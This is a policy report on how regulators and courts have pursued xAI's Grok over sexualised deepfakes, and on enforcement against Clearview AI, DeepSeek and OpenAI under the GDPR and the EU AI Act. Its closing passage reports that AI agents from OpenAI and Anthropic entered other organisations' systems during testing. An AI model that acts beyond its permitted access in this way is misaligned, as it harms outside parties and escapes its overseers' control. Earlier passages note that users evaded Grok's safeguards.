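California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January, the same day Dufresne widened his. Two days later he sent the company a letter telling it to stop immediately. Only a court could have ordered xAI to stop, although Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026) calls the letter an order. The letter meant that xAI could not later claim ignorance. In it, Bonta cited state laws on CSAM, intimate images and unfair business practices, and asked the company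 to confirm within five days what it was doing in response, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. California had not sued by the time Virginia and Oregon did.

On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia jointly wrote to xAI. They wanted Grok to stop producing the images and xAI to delete those already made. They also asked the company to let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. That control would have prevented much of the abuse, because users could have blocked edits in advance instead of having to find the images first. It would not help someone whose photograph a stranger had copied from elsewhere.

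The signatories included Republicans from Utah, Kentucky and Oklahoma, which makes it harder to dismiss the complaint as Democratic hostility to Musk. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, did not sign.

The city of Baltimore sued before any state did. It filed on 24 March under its own consumer protection ordinance, arguing that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) names xAI, X Corp and SpaceX as defendants and seeks penalties and an order requiring them to change their conduct.

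### The Virginia and Oregon complaints

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 23 November, the first state lawsuits over Grok's images. Both states hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. SpaceX had warned investors in October that Virginia might sue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes*. Each state sued SpaceX, X Corp and the renamed xAI in its own courts, so neither state has to rely on one subsidiary for payment.

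The central allegation is that the companies chose weak safeguards to attract users. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says they removed industry-standard protections and marketed a "spicy mode" to promote a product that lagged behind its competitors. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the complaint attributes this strategy to Musk personally.

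Part of the evidence comes from instructions that xAI published for Grok. In them, xAI told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). When someone asks for a sexual picture, a wrong guess about age can produce CSAM, while an unnecessary refusal does the user very little harm. The instructions are more reasonable for ordinary conversation, where those words can refer to adults and a chatbot that assumed the worst of everyone would be tiresome.

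Virginia also alleges that X made false or misleading statements in January about its restrictions, because people could still make the images in the standalone app and on the website. X might reply that its 14 January announcement concerned only Grok's account on X. Reports the next day that even that restriction was not working would be better evidence of deception, if the state can show that X knew.

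Oregon's complaint gives more detail on missing precautions, such as adequate testing before release and outside evaluation. It also says that the companies failed to monitor the tricks people used to get around Grok's limits. Online services must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. The complaint alleges that from 2025 xAI sent the center more than 135,000 reports, and that fewer than 13,500 of them (under 10%) initially contained enough information for investigators to act on (Silverman 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

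This allegation is serious because vague reports waste investigators' time and may leave children in danger. Such reports may not breach the reporting law, however, because it gives companies considerable discretion over what details to include. For Oregon, the allegation mainly serves as evidence that X's advertised "zero tolerance" of child exploitation was untrue.

Oregon also cites a rise in combined reports from X Corp and xAI, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January. This is weaker evidence because the reports include ordinary uploads to X, and a company that starts searching harder will also report more.

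Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, the profits from the conduct and a court order to prevent more of it. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. A thousand violations would cost $2.5 million, which is trivial for SpaceX, while a million would cost $2.5 billion, more than Ofcom's maximum fine even if that were based on the whole group's revenue.

Consumer law fits the harm imperfectly, because most of the women in the pictures were not Grok's customers and nobody deceived them about its safeguards. The states also argue both that the companies advertised Grok as unrestrained and that they misled people into thinking it was safe. The companies may call this a contradiction, but both claims could be true. The companies could have made different promises to different audiences, and their safety promises became more specific after the scandal.

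### Blaming the user, in public and in court

The company replied that it found such images abhorrent and that the people who made them had deliberately broken its rules and worked around its safeguards. It said it had acted promptly and that it screens every prompt and checks every image. The ten-day delay that Dufresne criticised undercuts its claim to have acted promptly. The screening claim is harder for outsiders to judge, because xAI told him it had filters before the scandal as well. The case will probably depend on how good those filters were, which the companies' internal records should show.

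xAI had already taken this argument to court in July with its lawsuit against a man who had used Grok to make such images, the first it had brought against a user. Suing him is reasonable in itself, and the prospect of a lawsuit may deter others. But a victory would not show that xAI was blameless, as the law can hold two parties responsible for the same harm. To win, xAI also has to rely on the fact that its own product made the pictures.

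The scale of some alleged abuse makes it harder to blame only the user. In a class action described by Michigan Public (2026), a woman in Wyoming says her stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images. If that is true, a system that checked every request would have had thousands of chances to detect the misuse. xAI has asked the judge in another proposed class action, in San José, to halt the case while it seeks to move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

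### Does immunity for users' posts cover Grok's images?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It blocks most state lawsuits over users' posts. It does not block federal criminal cases or protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content.

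Section 230 gives X a strong defence when a user uploads a fake nude made elsewhere. When Grok makes the picture, the companies would have to argue that the user is its only creator and that Grok is a neutral tool. But Grok supplies the naked body, which is the unlawful part. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the flat-sharing site Roommates.com had no immunity for questions that required users to state discriminatory preferences, because the site had helped to develop the unlawful content. Grok contributes much more to the content than those questions did. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not protect what generative AI produces. Their opinion does not bind judges, and the courts have not yet settled the question.

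Virginia and Oregon can partly avoid the problem by suing over false promises about safeguards, which are the companies' own statements no matter who made the images. The problem is more likely to affect the allegation that Grok was badly designed, though some courts have let product design claims proceed when they do not depend on users' posts.

### Free speech and the Minnesota ban

The First Amendment gives the companies a separate defence, and its strength depends on the picture. It does not protect sexual abuse images of real children. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made sexual images of children that involved no real child, although the government can still punish those that are legally obscene. State courts have upheld laws against sharing intimate pictures of adults without consent. A ban on any sexualised picture would be more vulnerable to a challenge, because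 it could cover satire or an ordinary swimsuit photograph.

xAI has already used the argument against Minnesota, which in May 2026 passed the country's first ban on nudification technology in websites and apps. The company sued on 27 July, days before the law was due to take effect, Fortune (2026) reports. A federal appeals court later put the ban on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. A pause does not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it leaves the state unable to use it meanwhile.

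xAI says it forbids undressing people, yet it is challenging a law against the tools that do it. This looks inconsistent. A company can reject a practice and still reasonably object to a badly drafted ban with heavy liability for occasional failures, but if xAI's safeguards work as it says, the ban should have little effect on it.

Virginia and Oregon avoid much of this argument because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. The companies will find it harder to defend a safety promise as protected speech than to defend an image.

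### Federal pressure on state AI laws

The White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposed federal law to replace them. The proposal was to exempt states' child safety protections, but that exemption would not necessarily cover a ban on using AI to undress adults in images.

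The order cannot cancel a state law without Congress or a court. It threatens new laws written for AI, such as Minnesota's, more than the general consumer statutes behind the November lawsuits. xAI has also challenged AI laws itself. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated its constitutional rights (Woodruff, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*). PPC Land reports that the penalty under that law is $20,000 for each violation, eight times what Virginia is seeking over Grok.

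## Clearview AI and DeepSeek: developers with no office in Europe

Virginia and Oregon are suing Musk's companies in the country where they keep their money, and European authorities can at least pursue X's Dublin company. Clearview AI, an American company that sells searches of a huge database of faces, has no office, assets or customers in the EU. Four EU countries fined it a total of €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024. By April 2025 it had paid none of it, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also had no European office, but it did have European users, so regulators could threaten its access to them.

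### What changes without an office

The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. DeepSeek offered Europeans an app, so the first condition clearly applied. Clearview sells nothing in Europe, so the authorities had to argue that making Europeans' faces searchable counts as monitoring.

A company with no office in Europe has no lead authority, so each national authority can investigate it, fine it and give it orders, but only to protect people in its own country. An authority can therefore act within days, without waiting for the Irish regulator. The company may face 30 separate cases, which would be a serious burden if it responded to them all but are almost no burden if it ignores them.

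The GDPR also requires companies it covers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU to deal with regulators. Clearview's failure to do so is itself a breach, as the EDPB notes in its summary of the Dutch case. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* reports that the company had still not appointed one by June 2026. A representative would have made it easier to deliver documents but would not have had to pay the fines.

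A state normally collects an unpaid fine by seizing the company's bank accounts or property, or payments that local customers owe it, but in Clearview's case there is nothing to seize.

### The face database

Clearview's programs copy photographs from public web pages, along with details such as the page's address. The company discards pictures without faces. An algorithm turns each remaining face into a long list of numbers, so that similar faces have similar numbers. A client, usually a police force, uploads a photograph of someone it wants to identify, and the system returns up to 120 similar pictures with links to their sources. This account comes from the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), a British appeal judgment.

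Clearview said it had more than 3 billion images when privacy groups complained about it in May 2021. It had over 20 billion by October 2022 and 60 billion by May 2025, so the database grew about twentyfold while regulators were pursuing the company.

People in Clearview's database may never have used or heard of the company. An authority can protect people from a chatbot by blocking access to it, but blocking Clearview's website in France would not protect French people whose photographs are stored on a server in America.

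### Two joint investigations

In February 2020, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta began a joint investigation of Clearview. Clearview stopped serving Canadian clients that July. In February 2021 the four authorities published a single report, which found that Clearview had broken federal and provincial law by collecting faces without consent. They told it to stop and to delete Canadians' images, and Clearview refused.

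The federal commissioner had the widest reach but could not issue orders. The three provincial commissioners could, and they did so in December 2021, which made this a good division of labour. Clearview challenged the orders in court, lost in British Columbia in December 2024, and was still involved in Canadian appeals in October 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

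Britain's ICO and its Australian counterpart opened a joint investigation into Clearview AI in July 2020. They gathered evidence together, then decided separately under their own laws. In October 2021 the Australian regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and to delete, within 90 days, those it already had. In August 2024 the Australian commissioner said she would take no further action, partly because authorities in other countries had already pursued the company. This was a sensible use of a small budget, but if every authority reasoned the same way, none would take enforcement action.

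Clearview withdrew from these markets. In Britain it had run only a trial, with 721 searches between June 2019 and March 2020. Withdrawing meant losing only a few police clients, and it did not remove anyone's face from the database.

### The fines

On 27 May 2021, privacy groups filed similar complaints against Clearview AI in Britain, France, Italy, Greece and Austria, as Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* recounts. The national authorities decided them one by one over the next two years. The Netherlands also fined the company in 2024.

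| Authority | Decision | Amount | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | No |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million | No, appeal pending |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | No |
| France, for disobeying its order | May 2023 | €5.2 million | No |
| Netherlands | May 2024, announced that September | €30.5 million | No |

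The EU entries are current to April 2025, and Vlačihová's overview in June 2026 still described Europe as regulating without enforcing. Austria's data protection authority found in May 2023 that Clearview had broken the law and ordered it to erase one complainant's data, but did not fine it, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023).

When it fined Clearview, the French authority also ordered the company to stop collecting the data of people in France and to delete what it held. Clearview had two months to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 a day. It sent no proof of compliance, and the authority charged it €5.2 million for the delay, equal to 52 days at the daily rate, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Clearview had paid none of the French penalties.

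Clearview easily meets the test for an uncooperative company in France, where it ignored a formal demand in 2021, skipped its hearing the next year, and let the order's deadline pass. *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*, from Privacy Laws & Business, reports that the company did not object to the Dutch decision and so can no longer appeal. Clearview's complaint that the decision was "devoid of due process", quoted by Tech Monitor, is therefore hard to take seriously. In Britain, by contrast, Clearview has answered the regulator and appealed through the courts.

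### Why nobody has collected

Because Clearview had no representative in the EU, the Greek authority sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where Clearview had its legal address. In September 2024 the consulate recorded that no representative had come to receive it. The tax office would normally collect such a fine, but the authority told Solomon that it could not start the process because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. Officials said privately that they had never expected payment and had chosen the maximum amount as a public signal.

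Delivering the papers would not ensure that the fines were collected. No treaty obliges the United States to collect European privacy fines, and American courts often refuse to enforce foreign penalties. A study for the EDPB warned about this in 2021, before regulators issued any of these fines.

Italy was more hopeful. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025) reports that Guido Scorza, one of Italy's commissioners, said in April 2025 that he was working with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to notify Clearview officially, after which an American judge might order it to cooperate. France has reportedly approached the FTC too. The plan seems optimistic, because the FTC can help to deliver documents and share evidence, but delivery alone would not make an American court enforce an Italian fine.

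Clearview might also be unable to pay. In a nationwide class action in the United States, the claimants settled for a 23% stake in the company instead of cash. Their side valued the stake at about $52 million. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a federal appeals court rejected the deal in July 2026 because no representative of the nationwide group had agreed to its "meager" benefits. At the claimants' valuation, the EU fines would equal almost half of the company's total value.

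The Dutch authority has instead targeted Clearview's customers, warning Dutch organisations that using the service would be illegal and could bring heavy penalties. Sweden had already fined its own police in 2021 for using it. This approach works because regulators can fine police forces in their own countries, but it protects Europeans only from searches by their own authorities, not from searches by police elsewhere.

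### What Clearview did for Illinois

Solomon quotes Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's founder and former chief executive, as saying that "it is impossible to delete data from French residents" because a public photograph does not show whether someone is a French citizen. He is partly right, since no filter could find every French face.

But Clearview did something similar at home. In May 2022 it settled a lawsuit under the biometric privacy law of Illinois, one of the few American states with such a law. According to the Upper Tribunal, Clearview then:

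- blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in Illinois
- stopped making face data from any new ones
- excluded images from servers with Illinois internet addresses
- excluded websites with words such as "Chicago" in their address

The same method would work for France, using French servers and keywords such as "Marseille". It would miss many people, because only about 2% of Clearview's images carried location data in early 2022, and it would probably miss a picture of a Parisian on an American site. Still, a partial filter would have removed millions of faces and given Clearview a much better answer to the regulators than saying that nothing could be done. The main difference from the French case is that an Illinois court could have punished the company for refusing.

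### The British appeal

The ICO first proposed a fine of about £17 million, then reduced it to £7.55 million and ordered Clearview to delete UK residents' data. In October 2023 a tribunal overturned the fine and the order for lack of jurisdiction. It accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain, but held that data protection law did not apply to work for foreign police and security agencies.

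The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025. Its *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) summary contains three rulings on the law:

- Monitoring can consist of automatically collecting and sorting data that someone may use later to profile a person. Nobody has to be watching.
- A company is covered if its data handling is related to monitoring by someone else, such as its customers.
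- The exclusion for activities outside EU law protects only matters that member states have kept for themselves. It does not cover a private company because its clients are foreign states.

The ruling restored the ICO's power to act, and the tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. But Clearview got permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

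According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the court must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, in which case it loses. If only its customers do, the court must also decide whether Clearview's work is sufficiently related to that monitoring, and whether the foreign customers' status puts it outside the law's scope. Rijo relies on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO in the case, because Clearview's own was not published.

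Clearview's last argument is its strongest. If Panama's privacy authority ordered a British supplier of the Metropolitan Police to delete every Panamanian face, many people in Britain would see that as interference in British policing. Privacy International replies that only governments can claim the protection states owe each other, and that Clearview does not claim it for its own activities. That reply seems right about collecting the photographs, which Clearview does on its own initiative before any police force asks for a search.

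Clearview also argues that a deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). This is plausible if the order requires Clearview to find every British face among 60 billion images, but much less so if the ICO would accept a filter like the one for Illinois.

Even if the ICO wins every remaining stage, it will have to collect the fine in America. The ruling matters more for other companies, including xAI. The rule on offering services applies when they are offered to the people whose data the company uses, and many women in Grok's pictures never used Grok. A broad reading of "monitoring" could help the ICO in their cases, although turning a photograph into a fake nude looks less like monitoring than Clearview's searches do.

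### Going after the directors

When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. In his view, directors are already liable if they know that the company is breaking the GDPR, have the power to stop it and choose not to. Clearview's managers could hardly deny knowing about the violations after Italy, Greece and France had fined the company. The Dutch magazine Computable (2024) describes the step as a fallback in case the company's fines can't be collected.

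The authority confirmed in April 2025 that it was still investigating, but refused to release any documents. It does not appear to have announced a result since. A manager in New York could ignore a personal fine about as safely as the company can ignore its own fines, at least until the manager owns assets in Europe.

On 28 October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A criminal case could do more than regulatory enforcement because prosecutors can seek warrants and legal assistance from other countries, which a data protection authority normally cannot. Executives could also face jail, as Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) noted, because Austria's data protection law allows up to a year in prison for using unlawfully obtained personal data for profit.

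The complaint would be hard to prosecute. Clearview will say that it copied only public photographs, so prosecutors would have to show that it obtained them unlawfully. The United States would probably not extradite anyone, because copying public photographs is generally not a crime there. As with Musk in France, a warrant would probably just keep the managers out of Europe, which they may not mind because they have no business there. Austrian prosecutors had announced no charges by early December 2026.

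### Three ways of dealing with DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in late January 2025. The company's privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China, where the authorities have wide powers to demand access. Regulators in Italy, South Korea and Berlin had similar concerns but used different methods.

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January to ask what data it collected, why, and where it stored them. The companies behind the chatbot reportedly replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. This argument was weak because Italians had been downloading the app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante ordered the companies to stop using Italian users' data immediately. Because there was no lead authority to defer to, the Garante did not need the emergency procedure,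 which would have limited an order against X to three months.

The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before the order, which stopped most new downloads. But the order applied only to DeepSeek, so people who already had the app could reportedly keep using it, and the website remained accessible.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission negotiated with DeepSeek. It sent the company questions at the end of January. By mid-February DeepSeek had appointed a local agent, admitted paying too little attention to Korean law and agreed to suspend new downloads from 15 February. Existing users kept their access, though the commission advised them not to enter personal information. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without consent, including prompts sent to a Chinese company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's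 owner. DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts by then. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April with a revised privacy policy.

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to make its data transfers to China lawful or withdraw its app from Germany. DeepSeek did neither. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and asked them to consider blocking it in Germany.

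| Authority | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order of 30 January 2025 to stop using Italians' data | DeepSeek disputed that EU law applied; the app had already left Italian stores |
| South Korea | Agreed pause in new downloads from 15 February 2025 | DeepSeek made changes; downloads resumed after 72 days |
| Berlin | Notice to Apple and Google on 27 June 2025 | Neither company appears to have announced a removal |

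On this evidence, South Korea got the best results: a local contact, a change in how DeepSeek handled data and a published account of the breaches. It had an advantage over Italy because a regulator had already acted against DeepSeek by mid-February. The Korean pause was also less restrictive, since DeepSeek kept all its existing users.

DeepSeek has since become more cooperative. Italy's competition authority closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek was also one of the developers that changed, or promised to change, their data practices for the ICO. Haste may therefore partly explain its first reply to the Garante, which came in a chaotic week when the small company suddenly had users around the world.

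### Action through app stores

Berlin's approach gets around the developer's lack of a European office by going through the app stores. Apple and Google have large European operations to protect, and the DSA requires them to consider notices about illegal content. A store that leaves an app up after a well-founded notice may lose its protection from liability for that app.

But a notice is only a request, which the store has to judge. Here, Apple and Google had to decide whether data sent to China had adequate legal protection, a question on which specialists can disagree. Kamp had first consulted the authorities of three other German states, which gave the notice more weight, but no court had ruled on it. Apple and Google also have reasons to be careful, because removing an app for one regulator invites requests from others.

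Removing DeepSeek's app would also leave its website available, and anyone can download the company's open models and run them on their own computer. Running the models locally largely avoids the harm that worried the Berlin regulator, because data typed into a model on a German computer does not go to China.

The same approach might have been more effective against Grok's standalone app, which Ofcom and the European Commission mostly could not regulate under their online safety laws. Three US senators asked Apple and Google in January 2026 to remove X and Grok from their stores, but both companies kept them. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in December 2026, as the ban took effect, the Commission was questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users through their platforms. App stores can apply a clear ban more easily than they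 can judge a dispute over data transfers, at least when an app's only function is the banned one.

Governments can also stop using a product. Hürriyet Daily News' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by govt agencies* reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any tools others had built with them. This protects the government's own data without DeepSeek's cooperation, but it does not cover private users.

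### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI, too, had no office in the EU when Italy first acted against it. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI made enough of them for the service to return on 28 April. The changes it made included a clearer explanation of how it used personal data, a form for objecting to the use of that data in training, and an age check.

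The episode took only 29 days, even though the Garante had no more power over OpenAI's assets than over Clearview's. OpenAI wanted Italian users, while Clearview had no business in Italy to protect. Other European regulators were also starting to ask OpenAI the same questions.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, not informing people properly and not reporting the fault to the regulator. It announced the fine that December. OpenAI said this was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court decided only that Italy had no jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

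In February 2024, while the Garante was still investigating, OpenAI made its Dublin company responsible for European users, so the Irish authority became its lead authority. The Garante passed the file to Ireland for any conduct that was continuing, but believed it could still punish earlier conduct itself. The court disagreed. PPC Land presents the outcome as a way of gaming the rules, which is harsh on OpenAI, since many American technology companies put their European headquarters in Dublin for other reasons. But the result does reward a developer that opens an office in the middle of an investigation, and it penalises an authority that takes 19 months to decide.

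Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts this as Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action over generative AI, but it overlooks the €5 million fine the Garante imposed in April 2025 on Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika. Even so, the Rome judgment is a warning for any authority considering a case against xAI over the standalone Grok app. If xAI has no European establishment, a national authority can act alone today, but it might have to hand the case to the Irish regulator if xAI opened an office in Dublin before the decision.

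## OpenAI and Anthropic: the EU AI Act's powers over developers

OpenAI changed its European privacy regulator by making its Dublin company responsible for European users, but a developer cannot use such a move to change who enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act has rules for AI systems and for these models, which can perform many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office, wherever the developer is based. It has had this power since 2 August 2026, seven months after the surge in Grok's images. The Commission's first dispute over specific incidents involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reported those incidents to it.

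### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act binds the company that builds an AI model. It applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The DSA applies to Grok only through X, and the GDPR only through the use of personal data.

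Every provider of such a model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these include cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights. The Commission has four main powers to enforce the rules:

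- It can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model, with access through the developer's programming interface or to the source code.
- It can require a developer to fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". A fine of 3% of the SpaceX group's 2025 revenue would be about $560 million.

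The power to evaluate models may matter more than the fines. Offlimits could only try prompts from outside, and Canada's Privacy Commissioner relied largely on what xAI wrote to him. With proper access, the AI Office could run thousands of prompts on each version of Grok and measure how often its filters fail. The Office does not appear to have announced such a test.

The Act does not solve the problem of collecting fines abroad. Non-EU providers must appoint a representative in the EU, but Clearview ignored a similar duty under the GDPR for years. The threat to restrict a model is stronger against a company that wants European customers. The AI Office also has limited capacity. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety when Pisonero Hernández reported on it for the news service Agence Europe.

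Without these powers, the Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered access to a new model. IAPP quotes a Commission spokesman's warning that, once the enforcement powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". The approaching deadline may have helped persuade Anthropic, though the company could also have had other reasons.

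### The ban on nudification AI

The EU added the ban in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which otherwise mostly delays and simplifies parts of the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording, which forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A second provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

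Read literally, the ban would cover almost every image generator, because few developers can guarantee that theirs will never produce a naked picture. Under the preamble, it applies to providers only if they intend the system to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and they lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art, demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, and account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. The provider must also respond to reports of misuse.

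The ban covers users more narrowly. It forbids using AI to make such images, but the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A man who makes a fake nude from a colleague's photograph for his own amusement is therefore a matter for criminal law. The ban thus applies mainly to companies, which is unwelcome to xAI because it has argued that the user should bear the blame.

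The definition of intimate parts covers the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. The ban does not cover realistic images that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity. Many of January's images showed women in bikinis, so some images in a similar wave today would be lawful under the AI Act, even if other laws forbade them.

### Who enforces the ban, and does it reach Grok?

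The AI Office enforces the ban when the same company provides both the AI system and the underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is built into a very large platform that the Commission supervises under the DSA. Grok meets both conditions. The ban therefore also covers the standalone app, whereas most of Britain's Online Safety Act does not apply to it.

National authorities deal with most other systems, including small apps that run on another developer's model. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). This is a problem because some of the specialist undressing apps, which are the clearest targets, fall to the least prepared authorities.

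The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SpaceX that would be about $1.3 billion, more than the DSA's maximum for a single breach.

The table compares the ban with two other legal routes against Grok. "Covered" in the AI Act column means that xAI breaks the ban if its safeguards are inadequate.

| What Grok makes | DSA | AI Act ban | Amsterdam injunction |
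|---|---|---|---|
| Naked image of a real adult, posted on X | Covered through X's duties | Covered | Covered if the person lives in the Netherlands |
| The same image, made privately in the app | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered if the person lives in the Netherlands |
| Real woman in a bikini, posted on X | Possibly, as a risk X must reduce | Mostly not covered | Possibly, as partial undressing |
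| CSAM showing an invented child | Covered if it is on X | Covered | Covered in the Netherlands |

The Commission cannot use the ban to punish what Grok did in January. It needs evidence from 2 December onwards, and one picture would not be enough, because the result has to be reproducible. Reuters' January tests would be a good model because they compared Grok with rival chatbots, which helps to establish the state of the art. However, the testers would have to count only images that meet the new definition, and many sexually provocative pictures do not.

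xAI told the Amsterdam court that it had introduced worldwide safeguards in January. If they work, the ban should cost it little. The new law also weakens one of the excuses the companies gave in that case, that they could not test prompts about children because the resulting images would be illegal. The preamble says the ban should not prevent legitimate testing of safeguards where national law provides a defence for it.

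### Was existing law enough?

In January, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the DSA already reduced the risk of such images spreading, though she was also considering a ban, European Newsroom reported. One argument against a new law is that the problem was slow enforcement, and that the Commission could have used the DSA more instead of waiting for another law. Making and sharing many of these images was already a crime in several EU countries, the GDPR covered the use of people's photographs, and the DSA required X to assess the risk. An Amsterdam judge had also used the GDPR to ban xAI from undressing Dutch residents in images, just over eight months before the AI Act's ban took effect. That order is wider than the ban in some respects, because it covers partial undressing.

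The objection is right about X but much weaker about developers. Tech Policy Press points out that the DSA covers only platforms and search engines, not standalone undressing apps. A Dutch order protects Dutch residents, and a GDPR case against a company in Dublin can take years. The ban gives authorities in all 27 countries the same rule, which they can enforce without finding a victim whose data the company misused. Criminal law punishes the person who makes the picture but is often hard to use against the maker of a general tool.

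If a country treats AI Act penalties as criminal in nature, it must avoid punishing a company twice for the same conduct, so prosecutors and regulators need to decide early who will act.

The new law was probably worth having, but by itself it would not have stopped the images in January. The Commission still has to test Grok and be willing to impose a penalty.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

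In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing its AI agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations, also during testing. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. On 31 July, two days before the AI Act's enforcement powers began, a Commission official said the two companies would supply more information and left open a more formal follow-up.

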